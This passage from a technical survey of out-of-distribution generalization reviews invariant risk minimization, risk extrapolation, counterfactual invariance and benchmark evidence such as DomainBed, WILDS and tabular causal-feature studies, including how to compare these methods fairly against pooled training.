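IRM came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a network given no colour information, using only the difference between the 10 and 20 per cent training environments. The comparison with pooled training was not quite fair, though. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which someone building a real system cannot do, and chose the settings for pooled training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random, IRM still had clearly lower test error. But when they chose among the IRM networks by performance in the training environments, the chosen network did worse on the test than a constant output of zero.

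Arjovsky and colleagues also explain why pooled training often succeeds outside such demonstrations. Many image classifiers predict labels that people assigned after looking at the image. If annotators nearly always agree and follow the same rules everywhere, the relationship between image and label is stable and almost free of noise, so a network that fits the training data well is likely to learn it. In Colored MNIST, the reversed labels make the stable feature less accurate than the unstable one. An X-ray classifier may instead be trained to predict the result of a later biopsy. That label does not come from the image, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect a search for invariance to be more useful in such cases.

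### Equal risks instead of equal classifiers

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty, the variance of the risks across environments:

**Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ).**

In Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour misclassifies 20 per cent of cases in one training environment and 10 per cent in the other. A rule based on shape misclassifies 25 per cent in both, so a large β favours shape. With Arjovsky and colleagues' settings, risk extrapolation reached 68.7 per cent accuracy in the test environment. Krueger and colleagues also tried a version with negative weights on some risks, like the objective described above for invariant causal prediction, but found the variance penalty more stable.

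Risk extrapolation has an advantage over IRM when the environments also differ in how common each digit or shade of colour is. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 combinations of settings at each of several levels of imbalance. At levels where IRM never beat chance, risk extrapolation did so with 2 to 24 per cent of the combinations. A builder without test data would still have little chance of finding good settings.

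However, a relationship can be stable even when the risks differ between environments. If the noise N has a larger variance in hospital B than in A, predicting severity from the dose alone has a higher risk in B, even though the dose has the same effect on patients in both hospitals. The variance penalty then pushes the predictor away from the dose, whereas the IRM penalty for the dose remains zero. In simulations where the noise in the target differed between environments, IRM succeeded and risk extrapolation performed poorly.

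### Too few environments

With only a few environments, a combination of unstable features can look stable by coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model where the label is +1 or −1. Given the label, the stable features have the same normal distribution in every environment, while the means and variances of the unstable features depend on the environment. The paper proves that when the data are a linear mixture of these features and the representation is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor only if there are more environments than unstable features.

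Suppose two independent, unstable features each have variance 1. Their means are 2 and 1 times the label in the first environment, and 1 and 2 times the label in the second, but their sum has mean 3 times the label and variance 2 in both. Predicting the label from the sign of the sum is right about 98 per cent of the time in each environment. In a new environment where the means are −2 and −1 times the label, it is right about 2 per cent of the time. A third training environment with means of 2 and 2 times the label would have shown that the sum is unstable, because its mean there would be 4 times the label.

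Such a combination satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, so a better optimiser or a larger λ would not rule it out. Adding it to the stable features lowers the training risk, so IRM selects it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only unstable features can have a lower training risk than the best stable one. Text and images may have hundreds of unstable features, but few datasets have hundreds of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a similar theorem in which the required number of environments grows with the size of the representation. They called it pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments.

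### Unstable predictors with little or no penalty

The penalty used in practice compares a predictor only with rescaled copies of itself. Kamath and colleagues found that an unstable predictor can pass this test in every environment. They reduced Colored MNIST to two binary features, shape and colour, and coded the label as +1 or −1. Shape differs from the label in 10 per cent of cases in every environment. Colour differs from it in 20 per cent of cases in one training environment, 25 per cent in the other, and 90 per cent at test time. The results below use half the squared error as the loss.

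| Predictor | Training loss (two environments) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint (shape alone) | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the penalty, λ → ∞ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised version relies on colour more than pooled training does. In the second training environment, the average label is 0.93 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and 0.50 when shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1. The penalised predictor outputs 0.96 and 0.29. Scaling up all its predictions slightly would increase the error in the first group and reduce it in the second by the same amount, so the derivative is zero. The same cancellation occurs at every rate of disagreement for colour. Adding training environments with rates below 28 per cent therefore doesn't change the result, because this predictor still has no penalty and a lower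 training loss than one based on shape alone.

The failure was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained a standard network on coloured images with these rates, with IRM and pooled training having about the same test loss. On the original Colored MNIST problem, where colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, the full constraint and the penalised version lead to the same predictor.

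Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a different failure for nonlinear representations. With many unstable features, almost all the data from an environment lie within a certain distance of the environment's class means. One can therefore build a representation that, inside these regions, contains only the stable features and, outside them, contains all the features. By their formula, with 500 unstable features of variance 1, one can choose regions that leave out at most about one training case in six million. The predictor then looks stable on nearly every training case, and its penalty is close to zero.

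If a new environment's means are far enough from those in the training data, almost every case falls outside the regions. The predictor then behaves like the pooled one, and it is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time if the unstable correlations have reversed strongly enough. The same argument applies to risk extrapolation. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, these methods offer no real improvement over pooled training. They prove that a bad predictor with a very small penalty exists, but not that training a network would find it.

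### Matching representations across environments

Another family of methods aligns the distribution of representations across environments. Some require Φ(X) to have the same distribution everywhere, and others require this only within each class. IRM instead requires the distribution of the label given the representation to be stable, at least in its mean. Matching the overall distribution of Φ(X) is a mistake when class proportions differ, as the pneumonia example showed. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give a counterexample to matching within each class.

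In their example, the label is positive exactly when a stable quantity s is at least 0. The data contain two features, x1 = s + a and x2 = a, where the offset a depends on the environment. Within each class, s is spread evenly over an interval.

| Environment | a | s, positive cases | s, negative cases | x1, positive cases | x1, negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
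| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x1 has the same distribution in both training environments. A rule that predicts positive when x1 is at least 1.5 makes no training errors. In the new environment, it finds only a quarter of the positive cases, and its overall accuracy is 62.5 per cent. The difference x1 − x2 equals s and predicts perfectly in every environment. But a method that matches representations within classes would reject it, because s has different distributions in the two training environments.

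IRM would not reject s, because s determines the label in the same way everywhere. But it would not reject x1 either, since x1 also has the same relationship to the label in both training environments. Both features allow perfect predictions there, so the IRM objective does not favor s over x1. Its advantage over matching is that s remains available, and more varied training environments could rule out x1.

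Mahajan and colleagues propose matching individual objects instead of whole classes. Inputs that show the same object, such as one handwritten digit rotated by different angles, should have nearly the same representation. On simulated data with a simple unstable feature and a more complex stable one, accuracy in a new environment was 57.6 per cent for pooled training and between 56 and 65 per cent for methods that match classes. Matching objects reached 77.8 per cent, but it required knowing which inputs had the same value of the stable feature.

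### Counterfactual invariance

For text, two versions of the same object might be sentences that differ only in something irrelevant. Many practitioners test classifiers this way, for instance by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checking that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this test into a definition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. Counterfactual invariance means that changing Z alone never changes the output of the predictor f:

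**f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.**

Real datasets rarely contain both versions of a text. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition depends on the causal direction and on why Z and the label are correlated:

- **The label causes the text.** The predictor's output must be independent of Z within each class. For example, a film's star rating influences what a reviewer writes.
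- **The text causes the label, and a hidden confounder links Z to the label.** The output must be independent of Z overall. In one example, the label is whether readers find a product review helpful, and Z is its sentiment. People who buy books may both write happier reviews and vote "helpful" more often.
- **The text causes the label, and the way the data were selected links Z to the label.** The output must again be independent of Z within each class, provided that Z has no real bearing on the label.

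The conditions for the first two cases appeared earlier, with the source of the data in place of Z. Veitch and colleagues caution against treating Z as the source of the data. Their Z is a property such as sentiment, which varies within a single environment and must be measured for their method to work. IRM doesn't require a list of properties to ignore, but it does require several environments.

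To apply the conditions, they added a penalty for differences in the distribution of the predictor's output across values of Z. They tested it with BERT, a pretrained language model, on two tasks using Amazon reviews: predicting helpfulness, which the text causes, and predicting whether the product had a clothing tag, which influences the text. In both, positive sentiment went with the positive label in 30 per cent of training cases. When that share rose to 80 per cent in the test data, the helpfulness classifier without a penalty did worse than chance. The penalty that matched the causal direction made accuracy vary much less as the share changed, but lowered it somewhat under training conditions. The wrong penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

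A predictor that satisfies the right condition may still not be counterfactually invariant, because the condition concerns averages over many texts. Full counterfactual invariance can also discard useful information. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, sentiment affects helpfulness through the level of detail, and an invariant predictor must ignore this information.

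### Three kinds of shortcut in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRM's success on text depends on how an unstable feature, or shortcut, becomes correlated with the label. They took two mechanisms, confounding and selection, from Veitch and colleagues, and based a third on Colored MNIST.

They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They kept this encoder frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output. Pooled training and IRM therefore adjusted the same weights on the same representation and differed only in their objective. The three datasets, each with equal class sizes, were:

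- 100,000 Amazon book reviews, labelled helpful or unhelpful;
- 127,600 AG News articles on four topics;
- 87,533 IMDB plot descriptions of thrillers or romances.

Grunenwald and colleagues treat the first two tasks as causal, since readers judge the text, and the third as anticausal, since the genre shapes the description. For each dataset they created the shortcuts as follows:

1. **Label-generated feature.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70 per cent of cases in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, and never in the test. They also made 20 per cent of the training labels wrong.
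2. **Confounding.** A hidden variable altered some of the labels. An inserted word indicated the value of this variable with an error rate of 1 per cent in one training environment and 10 per cent in the other. In the test, the word was always wrong.
3. **Selection.** They inserted nothing but chose which texts to include. In the training environments, 70 and 90 per cent of texts fitted a pattern, such as helpful reviews having high star ratings or romances having long descriptions. No text in the test fitted the pattern.

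The table gives the accuracy after the shortcut reversed, with pooled training first and IRM second.

| Shortcut | Amazon Books | AG News | IMDB genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM was more accurate in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new texts from the training environments, where the shortcut still worked, it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. If some future texts resemble the training environments and the rest have a reversed shortcut, these figures imply that IRM is more accurate overall once the reversed share exceeds a threshold of 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the setting.

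Two environments were enough here, although the representation had 768 dimensions. This is consistent with the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the number of environments needed depends on the number of unstable features rather than the number of dimensions. Each experiment deliberately varied only one shortcut, whereas two real platforms or hospitals may differ in many ways at once.

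Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the training environments. With identical environments, IRM behaved like pooled training. A small difference was often enough to reduce IRM's reliance on the shortcut, and larger differences generally improved its accuracy. Wrong labels hurt pooled training far more than IRM. For the label-generated shortcut on Amazon Books, pooled training's accuracy after the reversal fell from 41 to 6 per cent when the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 25 per cent, while IRM's stayed at about 67 per cent.

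The results for confounding are less secure. In a separate set of runs used to choose λ, pooled training beat IRM in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise, averaged over different strengths of the shortcut. Its lead was about 1 to 3 points even against IRM with the best λ. This contradicts the paper's statement that every version of IRM consistently did better. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ = 100 using accuracy measured after the reversal, so their main results, like the original ones on Colored MNIST, partly depend on information that someone building a model would not have.

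### Gender and actors' names as shortcuts

Inserting "moon" before every "the" creates an unusual shortcut, so Grunenwald and colleagues ran two tests with more realistic ones. The first used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They paired a profession held mostly by men with one held mostly by women, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The classifiers did not receive gender as a separate input, but names and pronouns often reveal it. In the two training environments, 99 and 80 per cent of people had the typical gender for their profession, while in the test nobody did. A quarter of the training labels were wrong, which made gender more competitive with other cues.

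Across ten pairs of professions, the average accuracy was 43 per cent with pooled training and 79 per cent with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28 to 72 per cent) than for dissimilar ones (from 58 to 85 per cent), probably because the gender cue is less useful for telling dissimilar professions apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47 per cent, slightly below chance. These experiments used λ = 1,000, ten times the earlier value.

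In the second test, they replaced actors' names in 5 per cent of film reviews with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. In one training environment, Freeman's name always went into positive reviews and Sandler's into negative ones, and in the other this pairing held in 85 per cent of cases. They then tested three versions of each review.

| Accuracy (%) | Pooled training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
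| Original review | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name that agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Name that contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRM made accuracy much more even but lowered the average over the three versions from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent. With λ = 10, the average rose slightly, to 74.5 per cent, but the names kept most of their influence. Even at λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 15 points and raised it on positive ones by 5. These opposite effects, which the average change alone would not show, mean that Sandler's name had become a sign of a positive review.

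### Fine-tuning and changing class proportions

All these experiments used a frozen encoder. Most builders also adjust the encoder, which gives the model far more freedom to satisfy the penalty in unintended ways, as in the nonlinear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Grunenwald and colleagues leave adjustable encoders to future work. They also designed their environments to expose a known shortcut. Earlier benchmarks on natural shifts, covered in the next section, found no consistent advantage for IRM.

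The equal class sizes matter too, especially when the target causes the text. As with the coughing patients, different class proportions change P(Y | X) even when P(X | Y) stays the same. If thrillers are common on one website and rare on another, no single classifier based on their typical phrases is optimal on both, so IRM would penalise a good feature. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore claim success on anticausal tasks only when class proportions are stable.

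A model developer who knows the training labels can weight the examples so that every environment has the same class proportions, then adjust the predictions for the proportions in the new environment. This works only if the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, weighting examples by label differently in each environment changes P(Y | X) and can make a stable relationship look unstable.

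## Testing whether invariance beats pooled training

The guarantees in the previous sections cannot establish whether a pooled predictor or one designed for stability will do better in the next environment, because they rest on assumptions about environments that have supplied no data. Researchers usually run a held-out environment test instead, training on all environments but one and measuring the error on the one left out. IRM predicts better than pooled training in these tests when researchers deliberately add a shortcut to the data, but under natural shifts pooled training usually does at least as well as the alternatives.

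### How to run the comparison

A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Set one environment aside, train both predictors on the rest, and measure their errors on the one set aside. Repeat until every environment has had a turn.
2. Give pooled training the same type of model, the same data and the same number of attempts at finding good settings as its rival.
3. Choose all settings, including the strength of any stability penalty, without using the environment set aside.
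4. Report the error in every held-out environment, together with the average and the worst.

Almost any new method looks good compared with a neglected baseline. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, software for comparing methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments. One dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The best published method they found for PACS had an average accuracy of 84.5 per cent in held-out environments, while their own pooled training reached 85.7. Pooled training also beat the best published results on three other datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that it did better because of a larger network, random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, for one dataset, more data. The specialised methods might have gained just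 as much from these changes.

There are two common ways to choose settings without the test environment. One is to hold back some cases from every training environment and pick the settings that do best on them. This favours models that use any feature that predicts well in the training environments, including unstable ones. The other is to leave out each training environment in turn and pick the settings with the best average accuracy on the ones left out. This is closer to the real goal of predicting in a new environment, but each trial run has one environment fewer to learn from. With only two training environments, a trial run uses just one, so a method that looks for differences between environments has nothing to compare. In DomainBed, holding back cases generally gave better results than leaving out environments.

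Information about the test environment can also leak in through pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. If a network was pretrained on thousands of sketches, sketches are not a new environment for it. The same concern applies to language models pretrained on large parts of the web.

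### How tuning on the test environment inflates results

DomainBed's results for Colored MNIST show how much the choice of settings matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each of the dataset's three environments in turn as the test environment. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks across all the datasets.

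| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled training, accuracy (%) | IRM, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases held back from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training environments left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Cases from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a clear lead only in the last row. Carelessly comparing IRM tuned on the test environment with pooled training tuned without it would give IRM an 18-point lead, even though the two methods are level when neither has access to that environment.

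The training environments may not show which penalty weight λ will work best in the new environment, but a few labelled test cases are enough to show that the colours have reversed. If λ is chosen using those cases, much of IRM's apparent success comes from them, and anyone who had them in practice could also train on them.

Luck also inflates the measured accuracy of the best-scoring settings. Suppose that 20 combinations of settings are equally good, and that their measured accuracies scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than it is. This error arises when an experiment uses the same cases to choose settings and to make the final measurement. DomainBed largely avoids it by using different cases for each.

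### Average, worst case and the number of environments

The averages in the table hide a large difference in accuracy between environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods keep high accuracy in two of the Colored MNIST environments but do badly in the one where colour usually does not match the label.

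The predictor with the lower average error can also have the higher worst-case error. In the poisoning example, suppose that nine of ten new hospitals have instruments with a noise variance of 1, and the tenth has an instrument with a variance of 9. The pooled predictor's average error is 0.83, against 1 for the dose alone, but its worst error is 3.56. The better choice depends on how much harm a failure at one hospital would do.

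When only a few environments have been tested, the worst result among them is a poor guide to how badly a predictor could do in a new one. If the m tested environments and the next one are like random draws from the same population, the probability that the next is worse than all the others is 1/(m + 1), which is 20 per cent with four tested environments and 5 per cent with 19. Winning in every tested environment is also weak evidence that a predictor is better when there are few of them. With two equally good predictors, one will still win in all four environments about one time in eight, even if the four results are independent. Collecting more cases within each environment solves neither problem.

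### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight other methods on seven datasets. However they chose the settings, no other method beat pooled training's average accuracy by more than one point. When they chose settings using data held out from the training environments, pooled training averaged 67.0 per cent and IRM 66.0. IRM was 0.7 points ahead on wildlife photographs from different camera locations, but 5.5 points behind on DomainNet, the dataset with the lowest accuracies overall.

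When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test environment, IRM slightly outperformed pooled training, 69.2 to 68.9 on average across seven datasets. The lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, and IRM was 1.8 points behind on average over the other six. They also question whether some of these datasets are realistic, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably start by labelling a few.

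WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, contains shifts that arise in practice, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals or between online comments that mention different demographic groups. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that various studies suggest no specialised method consistently beats pooled training on either WILDS or DomainBed.

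### Causal features in 16 prediction tasks

Most of these experiments tested training methods on images, where nobody can list the causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the features themselves in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 tabular datasets on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics to predict, for example, whether a person is unemployed or has diabetes. Each task had one fixed split between training and held-out environments. In the income task, the environments were regions of the United States, and New England was held out.

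Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. A wider group, the arguably causal features, also includes those that plausibly affect the target and those that may both affect the target and be affected by it. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, four are causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal group has 17, including obesity and diet, which people may change after a diagnosis. Another six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are probably effects of diabetes.

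For each group of features, they trained many types of model, tried 50 combinations of settings for each type, and chose among them by accuracy on held-back cases from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all features were the most accurate in both the training and the held-out environments, up to the margin of error. Predictors that used the arguably causal features were likewise more accurate than those that used the causal ones in all 16.

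In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between training and held-out environments for predictors using all features than for causal predictors. The causal predictors had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where they achieved it by predicting the most common label for everyone.

However, as with the stable classifiers discussed earlier, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of instability. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the most common label, so their accuracy rose and fell with that label's share of the cases.

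Reddy and colleagues report accuracies for the same groups of features on eight of the datasets, averaged over five random combinations of settings. These are their figures for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Features | Training environments (%) | Held-out environments (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 8.1 |
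| All | 85.2 | 77.0 | 8.2 |

Almost all the improvement in the held-out environments comes from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features added only 0.3 points, and for a simple neural network they reduced accuracy from 73.8 to 73.3 per cent. The evidence against using only a short list of undisputed causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for adding features with no plausible causal role.

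Eight tasks had enough training environments to test five methods that search for invariance, including IRM and risk extrapolation. None of the five improved on ordinary methods that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causal in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

Nastl and Hardt had probably misclassified some features, so they removed each causal feature in turn and, separately, added each remaining feature to the arguably causal group. They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. These and other checks involved 468,000 models. Subsets clearly beat the full set of features in the held-out environment in only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly, with schools as environments. All the better subsets left out the skill that the question tests. Since the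 skill is plainly a cause of the result, this exception does not favour causal features either. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for it.

These checks can reveal a wrongly classified feature, but not a cause that nobody recorded. The study also does not measure worst-case risk over many environments, because each task has only one held-out test. Nastl and Hardt conclude that data like these are unlikely to satisfy the assumptions of the theorems about causal predictors, though they do not dispute the theorems themselves. They also conclude that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods succeed.

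### Unmeasured causes

One assumption that often fails is that the data include all the direct causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that other features can then stand in for the missing ones. In their example,

Y := C1 + C2 + noise,
X := C1 − C2 + noise,

where all the terms are independent with variance 1, and nobody has measured C1. The feature X does not cause Y, but it carries information about C1.

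The best predictor based on the measured cause is C2 itself, with an error of 2. Adding X gives 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X, with an error of 1.5. If the mean of C1 shifts by δ in a new environment, the errors become 2 + δ² without X and 1.5 + δ²/4 with it, so the stand-in X also makes the predictor more robust to this shift. If extra noise with variance δ² affects X instead, the error without X stays at 2 and the error with X rises to 1.5 + δ²/4, so adding X increases the error once δ² exceeds 2. Zuo and Wang's simulations, with predictors fitted to 20 environments for each type of shift, show the same pattern.

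This account fits a result from the 16 tasks. Five of them included probable effects of the target. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the held-out environment in all five tasks. Similarly, X in Zuo and Wang's example has zero correlation with Y and helps only in combination with C2. The account also fits the large gain from the arguably causal features, since many of them may be real causes that the strict definition excluded.

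An effect of the target can improve predictions even when no cause is missing, as the instrument reading does in the poisoning example, so the match is not proof. Zuo and Wang also propose a method that selects which features to use in a new environment based on its unlabelled data. It improved on fixed choices in two applications, but the gains on census income data were small, so knowing when to drop a stand-in helped little there.

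### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues blame shifts in hidden confounders, and they add informative features that are not causes because of these shifts. They argue that learning a separate relationship for each environment also helps.

To show that such shifts happen in practice, they estimated four kinds of change in distribution in eight of the tabular datasets and found all of them in every one. They measured each shift by mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. For hospital readmission, with E standing for the environment, the estimates were:

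- I(X; E) = 0.097 for the features;
- I(Y; E | X) = 2.032 for the target given the features;
- I(Y; E) = 0.068 for the target;
- I(X; E | Y) = 0.107 for the features given the target.

These four estimates cannot all be right. The first two must have the same sum as the last two, because both sums equal the information that X and Y together carry about the environment, but the sums are 2.129 and 0.175. A yes-or-no target also cannot carry more than one bit, so an estimate of about 2 for I(Y; E | X) is impossible. Seven of the eight datasets have this problem. If the other three estimates are correct, the change in the relationship between features and target lies between 0.02 and 0.42 across the eight datasets, and is often far smaller than reported.

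Even accurate estimates would not show that hidden confounders caused the four shifts, since different rules for assigning labels can also produce all four. Hidden confounding remains plausible in social and medical data. Predictors with more features are more accurate, but this supports hidden confounding no more than it supports Zuo and Wang's simpler account, in which a cause is missing but need not influence the measured causes.

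### Shifts below the break-even point

Pooled training can also win when every cause is present, if the unstable features do not change enough. By the error formula for the poisoning example, a predictor with weight b on the reading does exactly as well as the dose alone when

**t = 2/b − 1.**

For the pooled predictor, with b = 0.615, this gives the earlier break-even noise variance of 2.25. Pooled training sets b = 1/(1 + t̄), where t̄ is the average noise variance in the training hospitals, so the threshold is also 1 + 2t̄. Here t̄ is 0.625, so a new instrument's noise variance has to be 3.6 times the training average before the builder should prefer the dose alone.

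More varied training data raise the break-even point. Adding a third hospital of equal size with a noise variance of 4 increases the average noise variance to 1.75 and the break-even point to 4.5. Pooled training then gives the reading less weight even without a stability penalty, which may be one reason it does well on datasets with many different environments.

Reversing a relationship harms prediction much more than adding noise does. Suppose a new instrument's scale runs backwards, so that X2 := −Y + M, and the dose has variance 1. With ordinary noise of variance 0.625, the pooled predictor's error is about 4.4. IRM succeeded mostly on planted shortcuts that reversed in the test. Natural shifts may more often weaken a relationship than reverse it, which would explain why IRM's success in controlled experiments has not carried over to the benchmarks.

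The 16 tabular tasks are consistent with this explanation. The predictors lost accuracy in new environments, so the shifts were not mild in every respect, but predictors using all features lost no more than those using only causal features. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features had the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They also explain that no trade-off arises if environments differ only in how often each combination of feature values occurs. The best possible classifier for one environment is then also the best for the others, and a builder should use all the features to approximate it as closely as possible. To establish that a shift was mild, however, one has to measure how much the relationship between the features and the target changed, not just observe that pooled training won.

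### Benchmarks without the relevant shifts

An experiment can show the benefit of avoiding unstable features only if its test environments disrupt those features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks do not meet this condition. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers plot many models' accuracy in the training environments against their accuracy in the test environment, the points often lie close to a rising line. If unstable features did serious harm in the test environment, the models that relied on them most would tend to do better in training and worse in the test, and the line would not rise.

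Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), illustrates the danger of relying on unstable features with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will do well on similar images but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

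Models with higher accuracy in the training environments may do better on the test environment as a whole but worse on some of its cases. For several datasets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models and then searched the test environment for such cases. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between training-environment and test accuracy was 0.86 over all cases, but −0.60 over a selected group containing 77 per cent of them. In CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, the correlation was negative over a group containing about half of the test cases. In PACS, the largest such group contained only 6 per cent.

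A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the final correlations on models they had not used in the search. Random groups of cases kept a strong positive correlation. Unstable features can cause a negative correlation, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also produce one. Different labelling rules in the test environment might have a similar effect, because a model that has learned the training rules well would disagree more often with the new labels.

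This criticism weakens the conclusions from DomainBed and WILDS, but it does not show that invariance would beat pooled training on better benchmarks. The audit covered mainly image datasets, so it does not directly explain the results on the 16 tabular tasks. Selecting only datasets with harmful shifts also does not measure how common those shifts are in practice. If they are rare in a builder's own application, a benchmark without them may be more realistic.

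### When invariance should pay

The theory and the experiments suggest five conditions that favour a stable predictor, and a builder can check each of them at least roughly:

1. **A relationship that the pooled predictor uses has already changed between known environments.** Compare the pooled predictor's error in a held-out environment with that of a model trained on part of that environment's own data. If both errors are high, the environment may simply be harder to predict.
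2. **Future changes are likely to pass the break-even point.** Alter the suspect feature in the test data by increasing amounts, for example by adding noise or reversing its link with the label, until the stable predictor overtakes the pooled one. Then ask people who know the data sources whether a change of that size is plausible.
3. **The stable features predict well by themselves.** Compare the stable predictor with one that always gives the most common label. In seven of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the causal features would have failed this check.
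4. **The label mechanism is the same everywhere.** Ask one group of annotators to relabel a sample from every environment. If their labels match the originals well in some environments and badly in others, the rules differ, and no choice of features will fully correct for that.
5. **The environments are varied enough to expose the unstable features.** Remove one training environment at a time and refit the stable predictor. If its features or its predictions change greatly, it probably depends on coincidences among a few environments.

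Labelled cases from the new environment reduce the need for any of this, because they allow a direct comparison of the two predictors. In the poisoning example with normally distributed noise, about 16 patients from a hospital with a noise variance of 9 are enough to make the average difference between the predictors' squared errors twice its standard error. At a variance of 2.5, just above the break-even point, it takes about 1,700 patients, but choosing the wrong predictor there would raise the error by less than 10 per cent.

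Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study this choice for linear regression. Their procedure starts with a list of feature sets that may be invariant according to causal knowledge, fits a predictor for each set on data from the old environments, and uses n labelled cases from the new environment to help choose among them. With enough old data and a limited shift in the features, the procedure can match the best candidate if that candidate's risk is lower than every other's by roughly log(number of candidates)/n. Simple validation may need a gap of order 1/√n. They also prove that no method can reliably exploit the list when the gap is much smaller than their procedure's threshold. Large shifts tend to create large gaps between candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment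 is very different and labels from it are scarce.

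## What changes when a hate speech detector moves to another platform

Hate speech detectors often do badly on platforms that were not in their training data, and some of their designers have turned to Bühlmann's work for a remedy. Moving to a new platform may change who is targeted, the slang people use, the share of posts that are hateful and the definition of hate. Bühlmann's conditions allow only some of these changes.

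### Scoring a detector

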